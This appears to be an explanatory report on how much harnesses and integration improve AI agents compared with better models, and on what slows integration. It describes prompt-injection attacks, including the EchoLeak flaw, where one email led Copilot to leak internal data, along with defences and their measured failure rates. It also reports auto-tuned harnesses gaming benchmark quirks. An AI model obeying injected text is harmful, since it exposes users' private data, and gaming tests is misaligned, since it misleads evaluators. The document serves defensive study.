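METR tested how much it could improve an agent built on GPT-4. The 195 test tasks included fixing faulty servers, building simple web services, answering difficult science questions and making rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point more tokens no longer helped.

METR first put three versions of GPT-4 into the same basic harness, which could run commands and Python code. It then kept the June 2023 version and improved the harness, adding tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structuring the model's reasoning. In the final version of the harness, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one.

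| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before further training, basic harness | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4 as updated in June 2023, basic harness | 30% (± 6) |
| The same GPT-4, more tools and a choice of eight actions | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's further training added about 25 points, roughly as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best harness. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's basic harness with the same model.

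On Davidson and colleagues' scale, an 8-point gain is roughly equivalent to doubling training compute (10^(8/25) ≈ 2), assuming that GPT-4 took ten times the compute of GPT-3.5 and that this was worth about 25 points here. The estimate again extrapolates from only two data points, and the true multiplier could easily be 1, meaning no gain. Even so, the estimate is well below the multipliers of 5 to 20 or more that Davidson and colleagues found for most enhancements.

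The two studies mostly measured different things. Many of Davidson and colleagues' figures compare a model that has some help with one that has none. METR compared a full set of tools with a basic one, since every agent in its experiment, including the one that scored 5%, could already run code. A model without any tools couldn't have fixed a server. METR's result is evidence that a competently trained model with a few general tools is hard to improve by adding more, but it provides little evidence about the value of the first tool.

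METR says its figures could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version of GPT-4, so the 5% may be too low. It chose some groups of tasks because an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. On the other hand, it left many obvious techniques untried and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service.

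### Later measurements

Both studies describe models that nobody would choose now, but forecasters kept using figures from that period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds gains from post-training enhancements to its estimate of how fast AI is improving, but notes that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023. SaferAI, a non-profit, has tried to project such gains into the future.

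The most careful later measurement of an added tool is of retrieval, in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion weights, then let each one search the text it had learned from. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Because the models belonged to one family, the researchers could fit a curve to their scores instead of comparing unrelated systems.

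| Training compute (operations) | Score without search | Score with search | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The average is 4.9, at the bottom of the range in the 2023 review, and the gain shrinks as the models get larger. The last figure depends on extending the curve to nearly three times the compute of the largest model, but the decline starts well before that. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 27 times as many as the largest model here. So search over public text is probably worth less than a threefold increase in training compute to a current model on exam questions like these. Search can help far more with obscure facts. When Fang and colleagues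 gave a search system to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 1.5% to 74.0%.

For Llama on MMLU, Fang and colleagues found that search was worth a 3.56-fold increase in training compute, and taking the most common of several answers was worth a 2.10-fold increase. The two together were worth an 8.14-fold increase, slightly more than the product of their separate gains, which is about 7.5. Davidson and colleagues had suspected in their 2023 review that combining enhancements would give much less than the product. Fang and colleagues' result comes from one small model on one test and is measured against a curve fitted to other models.

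In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the value of retrieval in training text instead of compute. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights and calculated how many training tokens each token in the search collection could replace. Once a model had trained on more than about five tokens per weight, each token in the collection replaced several training tokens. But the benefit levelled off early, and a collection with one token per weight typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed.

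They also found that whether small or large models gained more from search depended on the score used. Search raised the probability of the correct answer more in small models, but raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more in large ones. Their largest model was smaller than Fang and colleagues' smallest, so the gain in accuracy may rise with model size at first and then fall.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same metric to reasoning training, which is not integration. It estimates a gain of around 10 for early reasoning models, with individual estimates from about 1 to 100. OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on a set of difficult science questions. Gains of this size are ordinary in the 2023 review, but reasoning training helped on about 90% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, while most tools help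 with only a few kinds of task.

Estimates for newer models are scarce, partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders don't know *C*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists only three for post-training methods: the 2023 review, the estimate for reasoning models, and an informal figure from Anthropic of 3 times a year, published without reasoning. A single multiple may also be the wrong way to express the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) redefines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute, so any one figure applies only at a stated scale. In Fang and colleagues' table, for example, the same search system was worth 7.2 at one scale and 2.9 at another.

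Researchers testing agents in 2026 have mostly gone back to reporting gains in percentage points. Hu and colleagues compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified and found a gap of 19.4 points between the best and worst harness for one model, and of 22.8 points between Claude models in one harness. The first gap may overstate how much the harness matters relative to the model, because it includes the worst harness on the leaderboard. Nobody can convert the 19.4 points into a multiple of training compute without knowing the training compute of the Claude models.

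It is also unclear whether the value of a harness falls as models improve, as the value of search did on MMLU. In the scores that Hu and colleagues collected, the advantage of the OpenHands harness over a minimal one fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) suggests the opposite, based on a comparison of three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require browsing and tools. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the choice of harness changed a model's score by up to 28 points, and the most capable of the five models gained the most on the harder questions, contrary to the prediction made before the tests began.

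Further training may explain part of the disagreement. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that adding planners, search trees or teams of workers to a plain programming agent helped little and often did harm. It suggests that developers now train models to do much of what those additions were for, such as recovering from a failed step. But early versions of DeepSeek V4 did about as well in a plain chat as in the programming agent. The final versions, which had more training as programming agents, did clearly better in the agent. If the paper's explanation is right, the same training can make a simple set of tools more useful while reducing the benefit of an elaborate harness.

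## How gains from integration differ from gains from better models

A better model and a better harness can have the same compute-equivalent gain on one test but differ in most other ways. The model usually helps with nearly everything a product does, while the harness may help with only one kind of job, take a few days to write, and become unnecessary a year later.

### Whether the model or the harness matters more

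Published estimates range from the model and the harness mattering about equally to the model mattering five times as much. *How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separated the effects of language models and harnesses using scores from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It found that picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a similar result for software repair. With the prompt, budget and grading held fixed, the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

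*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues, collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own actions, and 38.8% in Agentless, which takes it through a fixed routine of finding, repairing and testing. That is a 15.6-point difference with the same model. SWE-agent with extra tools solved 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, a 24.2-point difference with the same setup. The scores come from separate reports with different settings, so the comparison is not controlled. The two Claude models were also released about seven months apart, and a different pair would have given a different gap.

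In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the model mattered far more than the harness. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, each model in two harnesses. Adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But their models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while three of their four harnesses were the AI companies' own products. Testing a wide range of models and a narrow range of harnesses will make the model look more important.

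A small calculation shows how much this choice matters. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, divide the variation in a table of scores into four parts:

$$SS_{\text{total}}=SS_{\text{model}}+SS_{\text{harness}}+SS_{\text{interaction}}+SS_{\text{runs}}$$

Each term is a sum of squared differences. The first measures how far each model's average is from the overall average, and the second does the same for each harness. The interaction term is large when some harnesses suit some models better than others, and the last term measures differences between repeated runs.

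On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in a harness called Terminus 2 and 74.6% in one called Mux. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% and 66.5%. The four scores average 67.2%. Each model's average differs from that by about 2.5 points, and each harness's average by about 3.4 points. Adding both differences to the overall average predicts 73.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Mux, so the remaining 1.6 points are the interaction between model and harness. The shares of the variation due to model, harness and interaction are proportional to the squares of these three differences. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.2, with OpenAI's Codex in place of Mux. Both calculations use a single published score for each combination of model and harness, so differences between runs are mixed into all the shares.

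| Models compared | In Terminus 2 | In the other harness | Due to model | Due to harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.7%, 62.9% | 74.6%, 66.5% | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | 35.2%, 54.0% | 49.6%, 62.9% | 64% | 34% | 2% |

On the same leaderboard, the harness therefore matters more than the model when someone is choosing between two strong rival models, but less when they are deciding whether to replace an old one.

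Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and its interaction with the model explained about a quarter of the variation in results, and no harness was best for every model and kind of task. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark.

Some of the differences these studies attribute to the harness only reflect whether the agent finished. In the medical tests, harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good their answers were on questions all of them answered. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving OpenAI's models from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but that a larger budget for each task closed the gap, so a user willing to wait would have lost little. They also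 found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, so small differences on that benchmark mean little, although correcting the faults barely changed the ranking of agents.

### Cost, speed and who can make the improvement

Improving a harness costs far less than training a leading model. METR spent two or three weeks of engineers' time tuning harnesses for two models, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million.

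A program can now do much of the tuning too. *Meta-Harness* (2026) introduces a method in which a programming agent repeatedly reads a harness's code, scores and failure records, then writes a new version. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the resulting harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best result for that model. The best, 81.8%, came from a harness whose published code did not reproduce that score.

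Outside developers can compete with the companies that train the models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's command-line agent and 80.2% in an outside harness called TongAgents. These results overstate the outsiders' advantage, because several teams were tuning their harnesses to this benchmark, while Claude Code has to serve all its users. On SWE-bench Verified, the companies' reported scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were two or three points higher than those from the best outside harness for each model.

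Improving a harness automatically still depends on someone having trained a strong model. Most of the experiments described below used a leading Claude model to write harnesses for much smaller models, and some of the stronger model's knowledge can end up in the code it writes.

A developer can change a harness in days, but has to do so separately for each product. A new model takes months to develop, but any product built on the old one can then switch to it, sometimes by changing one setting. A small company may therefore gain more by waiting for the next model than by spending those months on its harness. Waiting won't help, however, if the product's main problem is that it cannot open the customer's files.

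Better integration and better models can both make a system more expensive to run. With Claude Opus 4.6, the automatically written harness scored 13.5 points higher than Terminus 2 but read a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 79,400. Shi and colleagues found that the strongest models used fewer tokens than weaker ones at every level of difficulty, but still cost two to three times as much per attempt because each token was more expensive.

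A more expensive model can cost less per correct answer. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared harnesses on questions for AI assistants. On the easier questions, in a basic loop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 44 cents per correct answer and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 cost 24 cents, because Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right. A better-organised harness can also reduce the number of tool calls. On the harder questions, the basic loop averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt, while a harness that made the model write a plan first averaged 6.4.

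### Breadth

A better model tends to be better at most things. Shi and colleagues found that a single underlying factor explained most of the variation in models' scores across 54 benchmarks, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. Scores on twelve of the benchmarks roughly predicted how models would rank on the rest. Some specialised tests, including one on financial analysis, were harder to predict.

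Harness improvements often fail to carry over even to similar tasks. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used the automatic method to improve a harness for sorting texts into categories, such as the criminal charges that apply to a legal case. On three new sorting tasks, the improved harness scored slightly higher than the original on two when each had a single attempt. When each had 64 attempts, it scored 6 to 11 points lower on all three.

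One cause, visible in the code, is that the improved harness chose its instructions based on the number of categories and the length of their names. For messages from bank customers, this rule selected instructions that allowed several answers, which suit legal cases because a defendant can face several charges. When a customer in the United States wanted a new card, the model answered with two categories, one for ordering a card and one for support in a particular country, but the test accepted only the second.

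Many of the measured gains come from exploiting quirks of the test or from extra computation, rather than from a better way of working. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 21 cases in which automatic methods had significantly raised a score by changing the harness, the software around the model. They gave the old harness as much computation as the new one to measure the effect of extra attempts, and they removed any code that exploited quirks of the test. On average, at least 54% of the gain came from such quirks and 14% from extra computation.

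One test used multiple-choice mathematics questions. In 21 of the 35 questions used for tuning, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always the right answer. Three different methods each added this pattern to the harness. With one small model, the tuned harness correctly answered all 53 new questions containing such an option, but only 22 of the 71 others. On a simulated household game, one harness grew to 503 lines of fixed rules and scored 100% without running the language model.

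The results were better on SWE-bench Verified, where neither explanation accounted for most of the gain. Even there, two of the five improved harnesses did worse than the originals on new tasks.

These failures come from letting a program optimize for a score, and they are weak evidence about connecting an assistant to a calendar. That connection is narrow because it only helps with tasks involving the calendar, not because it exploits a quirk in a test.

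### Repeated attempts and the limits of a better harness

An average score does not show whether an agent has become more reliable or can do new things. Researchers separate the two with pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, and another solves each task 40% of the time. The first scores 60% with any number of attempts, while the second scores 40% with one attempt and 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% with five.

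To estimate pass@k, researchers run the agent *n* times on each task and count the successes, *c*. If they then pick *k* of those runs at random, the chance that at least one succeeded is

$$1-\frac{n-c}{n}\times\frac{n-c-1}{n-1}\times\dots\times\frac{n-c-k+1}{n-k+1}$$

Each fraction is the chance that the next run picked failed, given that all the earlier ones did. Averaging the result over all tasks gives pass@k. A task solved in 2 of 64 runs counts as 3% of a success at *k* = 1, 32% at *k* = 11 and 100% at *k* = 64.

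Kim and colleagues used this measure to compare improved harnesses with stronger models in the original harness. On LawBench, the test of criminal charges, a 20-billion-weight model with the improved harness beat a 120-billion-weight model by 16 points on a single attempt. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts. With 64 attempts, the smaller model solved 56% of the cases and the larger one solved 60%.

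Most of the improvement came from the small model more often solving cases it could already solve sometimes. With its original harness, it solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. With the improved harness, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 cases accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained in its single-attempt score.

A four-case difference could easily be chance, but the larger model also did better over 64 attempts on the other two tests of this kind, one on diagnosing illnesses and one on chemistry. Part of the larger model's advantage over many attempts may come from the original harness, which made its attempts more varied by showing it a new random selection of solved examples each time. Most people ask an assistant only once, and 64 attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one, as a test suite can for a program. For someone asking a legal question,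 the 16-point lead would matter more than the 4-point deficit.

The limit was clearest on hard tasks, where no improved harness beat the stronger reference model at any number of attempts. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one document, improved harnesses let an 8-billion-parameter model match a 32-billion-parameter one overall. On the questions labelled hard, over 128 attempts, the smaller model solved 70.7% with its original harness and 70.7% to 73.2% with improved ones, while the larger model solved 78.0%. All 40 harnesses from one tuning run scored below the larger model on these questions. Tuning again with more hard questions raised the smaller model's single-attempt score from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.5%, but its score over 128 attempts did not change.

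Those percentages correspond to 29 or 30 questions against 32, out of only 41, so the exact gap is uncertain. Results were more favourable on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and web applications. Over 128 attempts, the improved harnesses raised the share of hard tasks solved from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The best harness equalled the reference, which on this benchmark was the same model with more time to reason. This result therefore compares a better harness with more computation per answer, not with better training.

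A harness can extend what a model can do by changing the information the model receives. One HotpotQA question depended on a page about the film producer George Litto. The original harness searched once, then searched again with a reworded version of the question. It never reached the page in 128 runs, and reported that the producer of *Blow Out* was not mentioned. The improved harness used its second search to look up the name it had just found. It reached the page in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. Both harnesses used the same model weights, and more attempts with the old search would probably not have helped.

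### Whether the gains last as models improve

Hu and colleagues found in September 2026 that complex harnesses help stronger models less at fixing reported faults in existing software. They ran ten models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. OpenCode's lead over the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the oldest Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. The pattern was less regular in the DeepSeek family, where OpenCode added little to the early DeepSeek-R1, more to the middle models, and almost nothing to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models cannot use a complex harness well and that strong models often don't need one.

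Before collecting the data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace, an independent researcher, published his predictions, including that the harness would matter less for more capable models. He ran five models in three harnesses: a basic loop, one that planned first and then acted, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst harness for the three Claude models, from least to most capable. The first two columns of gaps exclude the Claude runs that a software fault spoiled.

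| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, spoiled runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |

The gap shrank as predicted on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus gained the most, rising from 56% in the basic loop to 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer. The gaps in the last column are much smaller and show no steady trend. On the harder questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 6 for GPT-5.5.

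The 28-point figure probably overstates the value of dividing up the work. The basic loop had a web browser instead of the other two harnesses' search tool, and it lacked their text editor, so part of the gap may come from the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a model that reasons before acting may do some of the planning that the other two harnesses add.

Although their headlines suggest less agreement, both studies found that the harness mattered less to strong models on more routine tasks but still mattered on some other work. When asked to write a whole program, for example, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in the minimal harness and 52.3% in Claude Code. A plausible explanation is that each harness technique loses value on tasks that models have learned to do unaided, but stays useful for a while on tasks at the edge of their ability.

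*HarnessX* (2026) reports the largest gains for the weakest model. On the simulated household game, an automatically improved harness added 44.0 points to the score of the small Qwen3.5-9B and 11.2 to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ding and colleagues found harnesses for the same game that replaced the model with fixed rules, and a harness that contains the solution helps the weakest model most.

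### How a harness's functions move into the weights

Developers can train a model to do on its own what it once needed a harness to do. Guo and colleagues call this internalization, and list planning, tool use, checking and error recovery among the abilities that have moved from the harness into the model.

1. The harness gets the model to do something it would not do on its own, such as writing a plan or rerunning a failed test.
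2. The developer records many runs and grades the results.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the steps in successful runs become more probable.
4. The model then tends to take those steps without the instruction, and the developer can delete it.

In the formula for the next token, the instruction was part of the context, *c*. After training, its effect is in the weights, *θ*.

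Step-by-step reasoning and finding buttons on a screen both followed this path.

*HarnessX* describes a system that does this deliberately. It improves the harness, collects the model's runs under successive versions of it, and trains the model on those runs. The combination scored 4.7 points higher than improving the harness alone. Training can therefore add to what a harness provides, though a stricter test of absorption would remove the harness after training and measure how much of the gain remained.

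Results on SWE-bench Verified are consistent with absorption. GPT-4o did much better when Agentless decided the order of the work than when SWE-agent let the model decide. Later models could make these decisions themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in the far more elaborate OpenHands. Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained their models specifically on this kind of task because it gets so much attention. If so, harness techniques should lose their value sooner in popular fields with automatic grading, such as programming, than in work that few developers train for.

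A technique that later models learn through training was still useful, because its users had the benefit months or years earlier. Records of its use may also have made that training possible. But a company whose product consists mainly of such techniques has to keep finding new ones.

### What better training cannot supply

Some additions make up for a weakness in the model, and others give it information or permissions it could not otherwise have. A more capable model would be better at reading a poor scan of Anna's boiler guarantee, finding the date on it and noticing that she has since replaced the boiler, but it would still need access to her files. A developer could in principle fine-tune a copy of the model on her documents, but the copy would be out of date as soon as her next email arrived.

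Permission to act also comes from outside the model's weights. An assistant can send Ben an invitation only if the calendar service accepts its request and Anna has allowed it. Guo and colleagues note that a model does not by itself determine what it can observe or which actions it may take.

| Addition | What it provides | What a better model changes |
|---|---|---|
| A plan repeated at every step | Organisation | May make it unnecessary |
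| A prompt to stop repeating a failed action | Self-correction | May make it unnecessary |
| Web search | Public facts | Less need for old facts, the same need for today's news |
| Running a program's tests | Evidence of whether it works | Fewer failures, but the evidence still comes from the test |
| Access to mail, files and calendars | Private information | Better use of the same information |
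| The ability to send, book or pay | Permission to act | Fewer mistakes, but the user still has to grant it |

In almost all of this section's comparisons of models and harnesses, every agent could already reach the files and tools it needed. The comparisons therefore mostly measure the additions in the first two rows, which are the easiest to absorb. They provide little evidence about the value of connecting an assistant to someone's mail for the first time, so a shrinking harness effect on SWE-bench is not a reason to expect that value to shrink.

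Better models can make access to private data more valuable. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 got far more out of the same novels than GPT-4.1 mini did. When the next model arrives, a user who connects a mailbox today may get more from that connection with no further effort.

The code that provides the access may not last as long. A model that can operate a screen can book a meeting through an ordinary calendar page, so a developer may eventually drop a connector written for that calendar. Anna would still have to give the assistant access to her account.

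## What delays or blocks a working integration

The case for integration assumes that the missing parts need only known engineering and ship faster than new models. Some do, such as the Model Context Protocol, which went from one company's release to a shared standard in about a year. But Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri would soon search a user's messages and act inside apps, and users didn't get that assistant until September 2026, by which time OpenAI had gone from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra.

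### Why a model can obey the wrong text

A database can keep commands separate from data. A programmer sends it a fixed command with a blank for the customer's name, and the database treats whatever the customer types there as a name. A language model has no such blank because it computes each next token from the user's request and a stranger's email together, so text in the email can act as a command, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, draws this contrast. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the centre's view that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can eliminate the database version.

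Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over instructions in documents, and models mostly comply. But this is a learned tendency, so a model can still follow the wrong text. Perfectly labeling every piece of text would not solve the problem either, because users sometimes want the model to follow a document's instructions. Anna, for example, may ask her assistant to do whatever the school's latest email asks.

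The damage from hostile text depends on what else the system can do. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that can read private data, read text from untrusted sources and send information out. Hostile text can then direct the model to fetch private data and pass it on. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, though an agent that can delete files or spend money can still do harm without leaking anything. A mailbox is one of the most useful everyday connections, but also one of the riskiest, because it holds private letters, anyone can write to it, and it can send messages.

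Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents, had a flaw through which a single incoming email could make it pass internal information to an outsider, without the recipient clicking on anything. The security firm Aim Security described the flaw in June 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it before the disclosure, and said it knew of no affected customers. The fix closed one route, but Copilot still reads email because its users need it to.

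### Defences against prompt injection

The simplest defences add wording to the context window, such as markers around untrusted text or a reminder of the user's request. Others use a second program to detect suspicious text, or remove tools the job does not need. On AgentDojo, a test with simulated bank, travel, Slack and office accounts, *IterInject* (2026) reports that standard attacks on one DeepSeek model succeeded 32.9% of the time with no defence, 15.3% with markers, 12.7% with a reminder, 3.3% with a detector and 0.4% with unneeded tools removed.

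The filter works so well because an assistant that only has to summarise mail cannot be tricked into sending any if it has no tool for sending. It gives less protection when the job needs the dangerous tool. At a 0.4% success rate, an attacker who sent one message to each of a million mailboxes would still succeed 4,000 times, unless the company noticed and blocked the message first.

Real attackers also adapt to the defences they face. In October 2025 a team from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported that it had tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences, and that against most of them the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

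*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attacked runs across 40 long tasks and found that greater capability alone did not make a model robust. Models seldom refused outright, and filters designed for chat did poorly when the hostile text was in files and web pages. The best single defence it tested was firmer wording in the model's instructions, though this affected how well some models did their ordinary work. The same kind of defence did worst in the DeepSeek test, so a developer can't choose a defence from a ranking based on different models and a different set of defences.

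A stricter approach takes the decision away from the model. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) describes a system called CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from and requires important ones, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields. If Anna asks her assistant to forward a report to Ben, Ben's address can come from her contacts but not from a sentence in the report. In its developers' 2025 tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a guarantee against this kind of diversion, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

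CaMeL is ordinary engineering, but somebody has to write rules for each action and decide which fields of each tool's results to trust. It also delays legitimate jobs. A plumber's account number normally arrives in the plumber's email, an untrusted source, so a strict rule would hold the payment until Anna confirmed it.

Scoring faults can make reported attack success rates too high or too low. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored one set of records and found a true rate of 1.2%, where a cruder scorer gave 21.7%. The cruder scorer counted a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what the agent used it for. A second fault lowered the measured rate by removing 91% of the attacks before the agent saw them and still counting them as attempts. One model had a reported attack success rate of 62.8%, but its true rate was zero. It reached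 the hostile text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it.

For now, companies can limit the damage from prompt injection, but making a model reliably separate what it reads from what it should obey would take a new invention. Britain's NCSC advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of attacks, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. In an everyday assistant, this mostly means fewer permissions and more requests for confirmation, which make the integration less convenient. This may be one reason ChatGPT could read Gmail ten months before it could send email from it.

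### Records that do not fit together

A safe assistant still needs the right records. Sarah Constantin's *The Great Data Integration Schlep* (2024) describes the work of collecting them, drawing partly on her time at the data company Palantir in 2016 and 2017. In the factories she writes about, some records exist only on paper and others only as scans. She had heard that a major aerospace manufacturer kept its quality tests as scanned handwritten forms. Modern machines produce detailed logs, but a log may be stored only on the machine that made it, where the team running the next machine can't see it.

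Before an integration can work, someone has to persuade people to hand over the data. According to Constantin, a vendor may find it easier to sell a large company software for millions of dollars than to get the data the software needs. Different departments' security rules can contradict one another. One company wanted prospective vendors to spend over $1 million on a secure room before it had agreed to buy anything. Some employees obstruct the work because they fear the software will replace them or make them look bad, and others are just busy. To deal with this, Palantir sent at least a third of its staff to customers' sites to set up the software, teach the users and negotiate for access.

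The data then has to be cleaned. For example, if two columns of a table contain identical numbers, they may be two copies of one sensor's readings, in which case an engineer can delete one, or they may come from two sensors that happened to agree during that run. The engineer can't tell which from the table alone and has to ask someone who knows the machine. The work of negotiating and cleaning grows roughly in proportion to the number of sources, and Constantin reports that setting up a large company's record system often takes a year or more.

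Language models should shorten some of these delays. In 2024 Constantin found it quicker to write a script than to get ChatGPT or Claude to reformat a file, but that is probably no longer true with today's programming agents. Many of her examples also needed tidy tables for statistical analysis, whereas a model can often answer a question directly from a scanned form. A software industry worker who commented on her essay expected AI to speed up data cleaning enormously and large companies to have the necessary connections within a few years.

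But a model can't tell from the table which sensor is which, or overrule a department that says no. Another commenter notes that banks grant access project by project, with a chain of signatures so that somebody is accountable, and that someone would have to be willing to sign for an agent. Constantin's account is one person's experience, mainly of manufacturing, but the problem is old and much more general. *Information Integration in the Enterprise*, written around 2008, cites estimates that combining information from different sources took about 40% of companies' IT budgets.

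None of this work requires a new algorithm, which supports the claim that the missing parts are known engineering. But each new customer requires a new negotiation, which weakens the claim that those parts will arrive quickly.

Private users have an easier version of the same problem. Anna doesn't need a committee's approval to connect her mailbox, but her two banks may date the same payment differently, and one of them may offer no connection. Rettig (2026), in *What's Still Missing in AI*, describes "printing" conversations as PDF files and pulling data out of Slack and Notion by hand to give to a chatbot. Google could connect Gemini to Gmail, Photos and YouTube without asking another company because it owns all of them, while a start-up with an equally good model would have to negotiate for access.

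### Services and regulators that refuse

Some services try to block automated visitors. Rettig found that browsing agents ran into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles used to keep bots out, even during basic flight searches. The agents handed the puzzles back to the user, but slow connections made even a press-and-hold button unusable. In an April 2026 update, Rettig wrote that agents had improved but still couldn't book flights or check hotel prices.

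That is one user's experience, and agents with the right connections can now do some of these things. The failures matter less than Rettig's explanation that companies block bots partly to stop competitors from collecting valuable data. A better model might solve the puzzle, but the site's owner can still object. Amazon sued the search company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Such disputes end with an agreement or a court ruling, and engineers can do little about them.

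Regulation can also delay a launch. In 2023, Google released Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in the European Union about two months later than in most of the world. Ireland's privacy regulator had said that Google had not given it enough information. The new Siri faces a much longer delay on European iPhones and iPads. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to let rival products work with its devices.

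Apple argues that regulators would require it to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without enough protection. It cites research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal personal data, the same danger as in EchoLeak. Apple proposed an intermediary program, phased in over 18 months, through which rivals could reach these functions. It says the European Commission rejected that and every other proposal. A Commission spokesman, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, replied that Apple had failed to develop solutions that meet European privacy and security standards.

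Both sides have an interest in their own account of the delay. Apple's security concern is real, but it also benefits if rivals get access later. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way to pressure Brussels, and that he said in October that about five more months was the best case. Either way, the software exists, and European users can run it on a Mac.

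### What a task costs and how long it takes

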